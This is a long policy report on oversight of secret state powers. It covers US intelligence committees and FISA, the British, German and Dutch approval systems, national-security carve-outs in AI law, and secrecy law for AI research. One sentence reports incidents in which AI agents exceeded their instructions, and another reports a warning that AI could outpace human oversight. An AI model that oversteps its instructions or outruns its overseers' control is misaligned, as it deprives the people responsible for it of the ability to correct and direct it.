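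In September 1974 the press reported that the CIA had spent millions of dollars undermining President Salvador Allende of Chile. Congress responded that December with the Hughes–Ryan amendment. It barred the CIA from spending money on covert action unless the president found the operation important to national security and reported it "in a timely fashion" to the relevant committees, initially six. The president's approval became known as a finding. The committees now had to be told about covert operations, though not necessarily before they began, and a president could much less easily claim ignorance afterwards.

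The same month, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The Senate set up a temporary committee under Senator Frank Church, and the Church Committee became the first congressional overseers to see the records of the National Security Council. Its investigators found several long-running abuses:

- The CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro of Cuba, the target of at least eight plots.
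- The CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters inside the United States over 20 years.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had tried to disrupt lawful political groups and had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he read as urging him to kill himself.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had obtained millions of private telegrams from three companies that secretly handed them over.

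The committee traced abuses to presidents of both parties and blamed Congress for failing to supervise the agencies. The committee could obtain information and question witnesses, often in public, but it could only recommend changes. Officials were rarely punished. In 1977 a court fined Richard Helms, a former CIA director, $2,000 for misleading Congress about Chile.

### Permanent committees and a secret court

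The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. The two committees have their own staff, question officials in closed session and write the yearly bill that authorises intelligence spending. They can therefore find out what the agencies are doing and have some power to stop it by withholding money. The Senate committee also examines nominees for the top intelligence posts. Each chamber has a procedure for voting to publish a secret against the president's wishes, but neither has ever done so.

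Other committees kept some oversight of intelligence because it overlaps with defence, foreign policy and policing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, some observers think this shared oversight leaves the intelligence committees with too little authority and expertise, while others think it makes more of Congress aware of secret activities. The second view depends on the other committees seeing the secrets, and they usually do not see secrets about the most sensitive programmes.

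In 1978, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to get a warrant from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes. The chief justice picks the court's members from sitting federal judges. To approve a wiretap, a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The act was the only reform of the period that let anyone outside the executive branch stop a specific operation in advance.

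The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret and for decades heard only the government's lawyers. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of roughly 34,000 applications, which critics took as proof that it approved anything. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, replied in 2013 that in a recent three-month period the government had substantially changed about a quarter of its requests after the court's review. A court that checks the details of individual requests well could produce both figures, but they are weaker evidence of how it handles a new legal theory when nobody argues the other side.

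### From the 1980 Act to the rules after Iran–Contra

By 1980 eight committees were entitled to reports on covert action, and the executive complained that this invited leaks. The Intelligence Oversight Act cut the number to the two intelligence committees. In return, the agencies had to keep them "fully and currently informed" of all intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned. This gave the committees a weak power to be consulted, since they would normally hear of an operation before it began, but the Act made clear that the executive did not need their approval.

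President Ronald Reagan's administration soon evaded even this requirement. In 1985 and 1986 it secretly sold weapons to Iran, and officials passed some of the profits to the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had forbidden the intelligence agencies to arm. Reagan signed one finding after the CIA had helped with a shipment, and his national security adviser later destroyed it. Another finding ordered the CIA's director not to tell Congress. The committees learned of the sales in November 1986, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. The Justice Department then argued that the requirement of "timely" notice left the president almost complete freedom to choose when to notify Congress.

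The congressional investigators' majority report blamed individuals who had broken the law and found no fault with the law itself. Conner agrees in *Intelligence Oversight*, a monograph for an association of former intelligence officers. The 1991 Intelligence Authorization Act did more than put established reporting practice into statute, which is how Conner describes it. It required written findings, prohibited retroactive ones and extended the rules to every agency that carries out covert action, including the president's own staff. It strengthened the committees' power to know by ensuring that a record existed. It did not set a firm deadline for late notice, which had been the main legal dispute.

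### How a finding works

Under the rules since 1991, a covert action normally passes through these steps:

1. The CIA or another agency proposes an operation, and officials and lawyers review it for the National Security Council.
2. The president signs a finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding names the government agencies involved and cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute. In an emergency the president can decide first and put it in writing within 48 hours.
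3. The executive reports the finding to both intelligence committees, normally before the operation begins.
4. Members question officials in private. If they object, they can press the president to reconsider or try to cut off the money, but they have no veto.
5. The executive reports any significant change to the operation.

The finding must also state whether outsiders will play a significant part. Government contractors do not count as outsiders, so a finding need not mention a company whose AI model an agency uses under contract.

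In extraordinary circumstances the president can limit the report to the Gang of Eight, but must give written reasons. The Gang of Eight consists of the two party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Since 2010 the executive has also had to tell the other committee members that a restricted briefing took place, describe the finding to them in general terms, and reconsider the restriction after 180 days.

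The eight usually attend without staff and cannot take notes away. They may not discuss what they hear with other committee members, their own lawyers, technical experts or the public. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a senator could reveal a secret on the Senate floor, but the Senate could punish them and officials might share less in future. In practice, a briefed member can object privately to the people who have already decided to go ahead.

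### Inspectors general and the privacy board

Congress also placed overseers inside the executive branch. The Inspector General Act of 1978 put an independent official in each of a dozen agencies to investigate waste, fraud and abuse, and Congress later extended the model to the Defense Department and the CIA. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) counts more than 70 such posts, 36 of which the president fills with the Senate's consent. Inspectors general can demand documents and interview staff, and they report to both Congress and the head of their agency, but they cannot order an agency to change anything. At the Defense Department and the CIA, the head can halt an inquiry on security grounds and must then explain the decision to Congress.

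The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes and advises the president and Congress. Congress created it in 2004 as part of the White House. One member resigned in protest after the White House heavily edited the board's first report, and in 2007 Congress made the board a separate agency. Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025) describes the board as bipartisan, with five members whom the Senate confirms for staggered six-year terms. The board can see classified files and publish its conclusions but, like the inspectors general, cannot stop a programme. Much government use of AI is outside its remit, which is limited to counterterrorism.

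### Surveillance after 2001

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without the warrants that the 1978 law required. Officials told the surveillance court's presiding judge and a few congressional leaders about the programme. One of those leaders, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney in 2003 that he could not properly evaluate it without consulting staff or lawyers, and kept a sealed copy of the letter. *The New York Times* revealed the programme to the public in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year.

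Congress responded in 2008 by legalising much of this surveillance. Section 702 of the surveillance law lets the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, even when they are communicating with Americans. Each year the court reviews the programme's general rules rather than individual targets.

A second programme collected records of most Americans' phone calls. The surveillance court had approved it since 2006 under a broad, secret interpretation of the law. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate intelligence committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked the question, knew the answer was false but could not lawfully explain why in public. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders.

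The checks worked much better once the programme was public. In January 2014 a majority of the privacy board concluded that the programme lacked an adequate legal basis. The board had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and arranged for outside lawyers to argue before the court in important cases.

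Evidence also suggests that routine oversight can change an agency's conduct. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a blog post that favours keeping the programme, summarises a report by the privacy board's staff. FBI searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, after years of criticism and new restrictions from Congress. The staff infer that the rules deterred unnecessary searches, but worry that agents may now avoid some proper ones.

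### The inquiry into CIA interrogation

From 2002 the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons and subjected some to waterboarding, which simulates drowning, and other brutal methods. For the first four years it briefed only a few congressional leaders on these methods. Most members of the intelligence committees heard about the methods in September 2006, hours before President Bush publicly acknowledged the prisons. The CIA's inspector general had reported in 2004 that some interrogators had gone beyond the approved methods, but that report was secret.

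The Senate committee began to investigate after *The New York Times* revealed in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of records. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of its report, which found that the CIA had held at least 119 people, 26 of them wrongly by the agency's own standards. It also concluded that the CIA's interrogation methods had not been effective for obtaining intelligence, and that the agency had misled the White House and Congress about them. Former CIA leaders and most of the committee's Republicans disputed these conclusions. They pointed out that the staff had interviewed no CIA officers, which was partly because a criminal investigation was under way at the time.

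The CIA resisted the inquiry while it was under way. In 2014 the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and its director apologised. The Justice Department had closed its criminal investigation of the interrogations in 2012 without charging anyone. In 2015 Congress limited interrogators to the methods in an Army manual. The inquiry showed that a determined committee could reconstruct a secret programme in great detail and help to change the law, but only years after the CIA had stopped using the methods under investigation.

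### The removals since January 2025

Inspectors general and members of the privacy board need to be free to displease the president to do their work. On 21 January 2025 a White House official told two Democratic members of the board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days, and the president then dismissed them. The dismissals left the board with one member, a Republican, and without the quorum it needs for formal decisions.

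Three days later President Donald Trump, citing "changing priorities", dismissed 17 inspectors general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. Eight of the inspectors general sued, including the Defense Department's.

In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that the president had broken the law, adding, "That much is obvious" (The Washington Times, 2025). But she did not reinstate anyone, because he could give the proper notice and remove them again a month later. The case was still open in July 2026, when she told both sides to prepare for further motions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The notice rule was meant to give Congress time to object, but it failed because breaking it had no immediate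 consequence.

The board members did better at first, when Judge Walton, who had once led the surveillance court, ordered the board in May 2025 to take them back. He wrote that unlimited power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order in July. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* explains that the appeals judges saw no clear limit in the board's statute on the president's power to remove members.

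That court then waited for the Supreme Court, which ruled in June 2026 that presidents can dismiss the heads of some independent agencies without cause, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, whose members were explicitly protected by law. The privacy board's members have only implied protection, so their position looks weaker. Their lawyer told the appeals court in November that Congress showed it intended the board to be independent by moving it out of the White House and deleting a crucial clause from the statute, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*. Even a victory would probably restore only LeBlanc, because Felten's term has expired.

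The inspectors general's offices still operate, but the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that the average office in a cabinet department had lost more than 19 per cent of its staff since December 2024. Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, report that these offices issued 15 per cent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. These counts do not measure quality, but offices that have lost about a fifth of their staff will probably miss more problems.

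Some replacement inspectors general have close ties to the people they must investigate. The new inspector general for veterans' affairs had been a senior adviser to that department's secretary. Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026) reports that committees were advancing six more nominees before Democrats take control of the Senate in January. One of them co-wrote a chapter of Project 2025, a conservative plan for governing, and a White House spokesperson has defended his record of loyalty to the rule of law. Some inspectors still confront their departments. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* quotes one who complained that an agency's "intransigence" was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications.

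### Reform after scandal

Most of the major reforms followed a public scandal. Reporting on Chile preceded Hughes–Ryan, the Church Committee's discoveries led to the permanent committees and the surveillance court, and Iran–Contra led to the 1991 rules. Judge Reyes also linked the inspectors general to a scandal. Her ruling opened with President Richard Nixon's resignation over Watergate and the public demand for accountability that followed, according to Law & Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*.

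Not every reform was a response to scandal. The 1980 Act came more from the executive's complaints about having too many overseers than from a new abuse. The privacy board came out of the inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose members worried about the new powers the government was acquiring to prevent another attack. Scandal does not always produce restraint either, since the exposure of warrantless wiretapping led Congress to authorise much of it.

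The best-known secret programmes have been exposed more quickly over time. The telegram programme ran for about 30 years before Congress discovered it, but the press revealed warrantless wiretapping after four years and the Iranian arms sales after just over a year. This trend may be misleading, because nobody can count the programmes that are still secret.

The first public disclosure usually came from journalists, with help from insiders such as Snowden, and seldom from official overseers. This reliance on insiders is a weakness if AI takes over more intelligence work, because fewer people would be left to complain to an inspector general or go to the press.

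## How do other democracies check secret state powers?

An American president can order a covert action alone, and the surveillance court is the only body that approves individual operations in advance. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands rely more on prior approval. In each, an independent body must agree before the intelligence services begin certain kinds of surveillance, including some aimed at foreigners abroad. The three systems differ in who gives the approval and how much of an operation it covers.

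### Britain's double lock

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British intelligence agency that wants to intercept someone's calls or hack a phone applies to a government minister, who decides whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, then reviews the minister's decision. The warrant takes effect only if both agree, an arrangement known as the "double lock". If the commissioner refuses, the minister can appeal to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who heads the system. In an emergency the minister can sign first, but a commissioner must review the warrant within three working days and can cancel it.

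The commissioner's office also inspects about 600 public authorities after the event. Its yearly figures show how rarely the judges refuse. These are the main categories for 2024, from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025):

| Type of request | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Interception of particular targets | 3,059 | 1 |
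| Hacking of particular targets | 3,036 | 8 |
| Bulk interception, hacking and communications data | 80 | 0 |
| Large datasets about many people | 159 | 1 |
| Keeping material covered by lawyer–client privilege | 144 | 3 |

That is one refusal in about 680 requests for interception and hacking of particular targets. As with the American surveillance court, critics can call this a rubber stamp, and defenders can reply that agencies prepare applications carefully and drop weak ones early because they know a judge will read them. Refusals would be rare in either case, so the rate alone doesn't show which side is right.

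The commissioners asked applicants for clarification 93 times in 2024, and most of those applications then succeeded, some after revision. These queries amounted to little more than 1 per cent of the requests considered, far below the share of applications that changed substantially after the American court's review. The two counts measure different things, so the gap does not prove that British judges are more lenient. But because the commissioners query so few applications, the defence depends largely on careful work inside the agencies, which outsiders cannot see. Inspections offer some support for it, since none of the errors reported in 2024 counted as serious, although the authorities reported many of those errors themselves.

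The double lock does not cover everything the agencies do. In 2024 they obtained 436 authorisations to interfere with property under a 1994 law that does not require the commissioners' approval.

The commissioner also depends on the government. The home secretary sets the office's budget and cut it by about 4 per cent, to £15.3 million, for 2025–26. This was even though applications for communications data (records of who contacted whom, and when) had risen by almost a third since 2020. After consulting the office, the prime minister decides whether to publish its annual report in full. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to give the commissioner some documents, the first time any public authority had done so. The commissioner challenged the decision and received them in September 2024.

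### The Intelligence and Security Committee

Parliament oversees intelligence work through the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses. The prime minister nominates them, Parliament appoints them, and they elect their own chair. The committee oversees seven organisations, which its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) lists as the three main agencies (MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ) and the intelligence parts of the Ministry of Defence, Cabinet Office and Home Office. Members routinely see highly classified material and are bound by the Official Secrets Act, according to Civil Service World's *Security watchdogs take aim at Cabinet Office*.

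Ministers can still withhold sensitive information from the committee, and it can normally examine an operation only after it has ended. The committee therefore has some power to obtain information and ask questions, but it cannot stop anything. It must also send each report to the prime minister, who can remove passages that would harm the agencies' work. The committee's report on Russian interference in British politics was due in March 2019 but came out only after that December's general election. The Institute for Government thinks the government delayed the report because of its conclusions, not to protect secrets.

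The Intelligence and Security Committee's longest-running complaint is that the Cabinet Office, parts of which it oversees, controls its staff and their budget. In May 2025 the chair, Lord Beamish, accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards for the committee's independence, according to The Record's *British intelligence facing 'oversight crisis' from government interference*. An opposition spokesman, using the committee's phrase, told the Commons that about £3 billion of yearly spending had "no oversight capability" (Westminster Brief's *Intelligence and Security Committee*). In April 2026 a minister said the Cabinet Office had agreed to the increase in resources the committee wanted, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). The extra resources will let the committee hire more staff, but will not by themselves make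 the staff independent of the Cabinet Office.

### Germany's Independent Control Council

Germany's current system began with a lawsuit by journalists from several countries and the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. They challenged a law that let the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) monitor foreigners' communications abroad. A commission already approved the surveillance of people in Germany, but foreigners abroad had much weaker protection. In May 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that the German state must respect the privacy of communications and the freedom of the press wherever it acts and whatever the nationality of the people affected.

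The court struck the law down and gave parliament until the end of 2021 to replace it. The new law had to provide for a court-like body with power to make binding decisions and a second body to inspect the service's work. Both had to be independent, with their own budget and staff. The BND could not keep files from them just because a foreign partner had supplied the information. This matters because agencies everywhere share intelligence on condition that the recipient passes it to nobody else, and they often treat overseers as outsiders.

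Germany's parliament created the Independent Control Council, which started work in January 2022. Its judicial arm consists of six experienced federal judges, elected for 12 years by parliament's intelligence panel. Before strategic surveillance by the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence agency, can start, the judges check that the BND president's order is legal. Britain's double lock instead requires a politician and a judge to agree on each warrant.

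A recent German case shows how a specialised overseer can shut out others. In December 2023 and January 2024 the federal data protection commissioner asked to see the BND president's orders for hacking foreigners' computers. According to the court's account in Omnilex (2026), the BND refused, arguing that only the Control Council could review their legality. In March 2026 the Federal Administrative Court held that the commissioner could object but could not sue. heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information* reports that the court did not settle the boundary between the council's and the commissioner's responsibilities. In practice, therefore, only the council's six judges can review some of the BND's most intrusive work. Papers from 2023 and 2024 listed by the think tank interface call for reform of the council and a wider mandate, and one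 criticises weak control of the armed forces' own intelligence gathering.

The government now plans to let the BND go beyond collecting information and act abroad, for example by jamming drones' radio signals or disabling the cryptocurrency wallets of hostile agents, according to osna.fm's *Germany Hints at BND Power Expansion, Critics Demand Balanced Reform & Oversight*. The 707-page draft law rewrites the BND's entire legal basis. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, an opinion for a civil liberties group, Schantz (2026) complains that the government gave experts unreasonably little time to comment.

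### The Dutch board and the 2024 law

The Netherlands adopted prior approval in a 2017 law that took effect in May 2018. A minister authorises an intrusive power such as hacking or bulk interception, and a three-member board, the TIB, then decides whether that authorisation is lawful. If the board rejects it, the operation cannot go ahead. At least two of the board's members must have been judges, and in practice the third has been a technical expert. A separate body, the CTIVD, supervises the intelligence services during and after their operations. In its early years the TIB rejected a few per cent of requests, well above the British rate, but here too the figure could reflect stricter judges or weaker applications.

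The intelligence services complained that the system was too slow for cyber operations. Russian or Chinese hackers can move to a new server within hours, and the services needed fresh approval to follow them. Under a temporary law that took effect in July 2024, services investigating countries with offensive cyber programmes can extend a hacking operation the board has approved to other computers the same target uses. The board also no longer assesses the technical risks of these operations in advance. In exchange, the CTIVD gained the power to halt them while they are under way, and the services gained a right of appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the board's technical member, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan.

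The new arrangement provides weaker consultation but gives supervisors more power to stop an operation. It works only if they can follow the operation closely enough to step in. If AI agents ran the operation and chose new targets in minutes, no panel could approve each step, and human supervisors would struggle to keep up. The Dutch law was not written with AI agents in mind, but it shows that speed can lead a legislature to move away from prior approval.

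### Oversight of the agencies' own AI

All three systems concentrate on how an agency obtains data and what it may look for. AI changes what the agency can do with the data afterwards, because software can translate, summarise and connect more material than any staff could read. A judge who approves a phone interception does not normally also approve the model used to analyse the calls.

The British commissioner has begun to address this gap. In 2024 the office defined the kinds of AI its inspectors should examine:

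- tools that help officials apply for warrants
- tools that help carry out authorised surveillance
- tools that analyse the results
- tools that manage which data an agency keeps, shares or deletes

The definition includes AI features in ordinary commercial software, which matters because an agency could acquire a powerful tool through a routine update. A panel of technical experts helped write the definition, and its members joined inspections at MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ. Inspectors now use the definition, but the report's chapter on technology gives no findings about any agency's AI.

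Outsiders have to guess how British agencies use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, concludes that they probably use it for translation, summaries, profiling and finding key information in large datasets. This account is tentative because the group relied on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries. Its legal argument, which is easier to check, is that agencies can claim exemptions from data protection, human rights and equality laws, and that the 2016 Act leaves serious gaps where AI is concerned.

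Germany's Constitutional Court has dealt with automated analysis more directly, though in a case about policing. In February 2023 it ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police combine and search their databases with special software. It treated the analysis as a separate intrusion into privacy, even when police had collected the data lawfully, and warned that self-learning systems could pose particular risks. If legislators applied the same principle to intelligence services, an agency would need legal authority for its AI tools as well as for its wiretaps.

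### The national security exclusions

Europe's new AI laws mostly do not cover national security. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. If a police force uses the same system for ordinary crime, the use is no longer exclusive, and the Act applies to the police use. A company that sells a general AI model on the European market also keeps its duties under the Act, even if an intelligence agency is among its customers. Those duties concern the model's safety and documentation, so outsiders cannot learn from them what the agency does with the model.

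The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has a separate AI convention that is open to other countries. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. It also lets states decline to apply the convention to national security, on the understanding that they still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention is not yet binding on anyone because it needs five ratifications, and only the European Union had ratified it by September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June.

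One argument for the exclusions is that EU governments have kept responsibility for national security and would probably not have agreed to let the EU regulate their intelligence agencies. Critics reply that governments decide what counts as national security. ECNL, a group that promotes civil society's legal rights, finds in *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation* that the definition is easy to broaden and that states use it to deploy AI without scrutiny. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, raise the same concern about biometric surveillance and automated risk assessments.

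The exclusions exempt the agencies only from rules written specifically for AI, such as requirements for risk assessments and human supervision. National surveillance statutes still apply, as does the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled under the Convention that bulk interception needs independent authorisation from the start.

### The legal standing of the UK AI Security Institute

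Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran the hacking tests of December 2026, is part of the executive and tests companies' models, not the government's use of them. It has no statutory powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stresses that the institute is not a regulator and that companies cooperate voluntarily, so it is not guaranteed access to a new model before release. The government once promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but has not done so.

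The institute answers to ministers. According to the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, the government moved it from the science department to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for AI adoption in the civil service. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department and attends Cabinet. The institute is now closer to the prime minister, which may help its warnings reach the top of government. But one department now both promotes AI in government and houses the experts on its dangers, a combination that also caused problems at the US Atomic Energy Commission.

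Parliament supervises the institute through the minister. In September 2026 Narayan told the Commons about several incidents in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including one the institute had reported (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). In November the institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. MPs heard this because he chose to read them passages from the letter, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. The institute was not on the Intelligence and Security Committee's list of seven organisations in December 2025, so the parliamentarians with the best access to secrets had no standing role in supervising it.

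The business committee wants a separate regulator with legal power to pause dangerous training and block releases, while the institute supplies the technical evidence. Those powers are aimed at developers and would not clearly cover an intelligence agency already using a model it has bought.

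## Should AI capabilities be kept secret, and who must still be told?

Overseers can examine only what others show them, so oversight depends heavily on who may lawfully keep an AI capability secret. American officials have two main ways to keep information secret. They can classify government information under a president's order, or rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it exists, even in private hands. Neither fits AI well, because companies now make most of the discoveries a government might want to hide.

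### Classification by order and Restricted Data

Ordinary classification begins with an official's decision. President Barack Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 lets designated officials mark information confidential, secret or top secret if they can describe how its release would damage national security. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. Officials must set a date for release, normally within ten years and at most 25, though exemptions can extend this. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, or classify basic research with no clear link to national security. But the executive enforces these limits itself, and courts seldom overrule it.

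Restricted Data is all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the material that fuels them, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has released the data. As Mark and Scher explain in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), such information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified without anyone deciding to classify it, whether it comes from a weapons laboratory, a company or a university. The secrecy has no expiry date. In 1954 Congress made release somewhat easier and let industry see more of the data so that companies could build reactors. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe it will harm the United States can go to prison, and the attorney general can ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

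### *United States v. Progressive*

Only one court has directly considered whether the government can use the born-secret rule to stop a publication. In the late 1970s Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public documents, factory tours and interviews. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling debate about the arms race. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article and sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and in March 1979 the government sued.

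Eight years earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test that came from that case, the government can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Judge Robert Warren thought Morland's article might meet the test. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he believed it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He barred publication because he reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage free speech, but wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation.

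At the trial, the government put much of its evidence in sealed statements, which defence lawyers could read only with a security clearance and could not discuss with their clients. Morland and the editors declined clearances because these came with a duty of silence, so they never saw part of the case against them.

The government's position weakened over the summer. A researcher working for the defence found a more detailed report on bomb design, which officials had released by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Then Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer who collected nuclear weapons documents, described the design in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case the next day, before the appeals court could rule, and *The Progressive* published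 Morland's article in November.

The case did not overturn the born-secret rule and barely tested it. The injunction delayed one article by about six months and drew far more attention to the secret than a small magazine could have. It failed because several people could work out the same secret from public facts, and the government could not sue all of them in time. Morland later objected to the principle too. In a passage that Mark and Scher quote, he argued that because the rule covers the use of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture, it excludes from free speech the only policy that has ever put the nation's survival at risk.

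### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on private inventions through the patent system. The Patent Office passes sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. Inventors can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. Those who disobey can lose their rights to the patent and face up to two years in prison.

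The number of secrecy orders in force grew from 5,135 in 2010 to 6,057 at the end of the 2022 fiscal year, according to Patent Office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists. Agencies evidently renew old orders faster than they lift them. Publicity can get an order lifted. In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for an encryption device. Universities and the press protested, and the government withdrew it within months. Most inventors under an order have no such support, because they may not tell anyone what they have invented.

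The Act would not cover most frontier AI research. It applies to inventions that someone seeks to patent, and frontier developers mainly protect their best training methods as trade secrets.

### Could secrecy law cover AI research or model weights?

If a company uses secret data to adapt a model for an intelligence agency, officials could classify that model, because the company would be producing it for the government. They could not use the same order to classify the company's general model or its unpublished research. The Atomic Energy Act's wording also seems to cover a workable bomb design that an AI system produced by itself, whoever owned the system. Broader classification powers would require a new law.

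Mark and Scher examined whether such a law would survive in court. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In their analysis, they are openly sympathetic to restrictions, but they still find serious obstacles.

The answer depends partly on what the government wants to keep secret. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. It probably gives less protection to model weights, the numbers (often trillions of them) that a model learns in training, because weights instruct a machine and don't convey ideas between people. Mark and Scher rely here on a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement to get a government licence before publishing an encryption program. The courts that sided with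 him stressed that researchers use such code to communicate. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

A law that classified AI research would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional, and the government would have to meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case. When it sought a ban on publishing nuclear weapons information in 1979, it could point to what those weapons had already done. Mark and Scher see no comparable demonstration of AI's danger, and they doubt that a court would accept a speculative danger, even human extinction, as grounds for a ban. On their reasoning, the government would have a better chance of restricting a specific finding, such as a working attack on widely used encryption, than a whole field of research.

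Requiring a licence to release a model would be easier to defend. Courts accept licensing that affects speech if the rules set clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban legal training for designated terrorist groups without proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think this reasoning would extend to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

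Either scheme would need an act of Congress. The Supreme Court now expects clear statutory authority when an agency regulates a matter of great economic or political importance, and no agency has such authority over AI capabilities. The Defense Production Act, which President Joe Biden used in 2023 to demand information from developers, is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict publication. Mark and Scher think Congress could follow the model of the Atomic Energy Act by defining a category of secret research in a statute and giving an agency the power to release parts of it.

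The born-secret rule for atomic weapons research, which classifies information from the moment it is created, is an imperfect precedent for AI. Atomic weapons research is a narrow subject, but a better AI training method improves medical software and hacking tools alike. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that no technical boundary separates peaceful AI from harmful AI the way enriching uranium to bomb grade separates weapons from power stations. A born-secret category for AI could therefore cover much of computer science.

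Secrecy would also be harder to enforce. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. Researchers can share methods from a laptop, and anyone can copy weights once they leak. Mark and Scher concede that the internet has made leaks hard to contain, citing Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who shared top secret documents in an online chat room in 2023. Prosecutors often avoid trials over leaks because the evidence would reveal more secrets.

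Approval for an agency to collect information from companies can take 208 days. Because AI moves faster than rule-making, Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from this process and from public comment. But public comment is one of the few points at which outsiders can object to a secrecy rule before it takes effect. Afterwards, the rule itself may prevent them from learning what it hides.

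### What secrecy gains and what it costs

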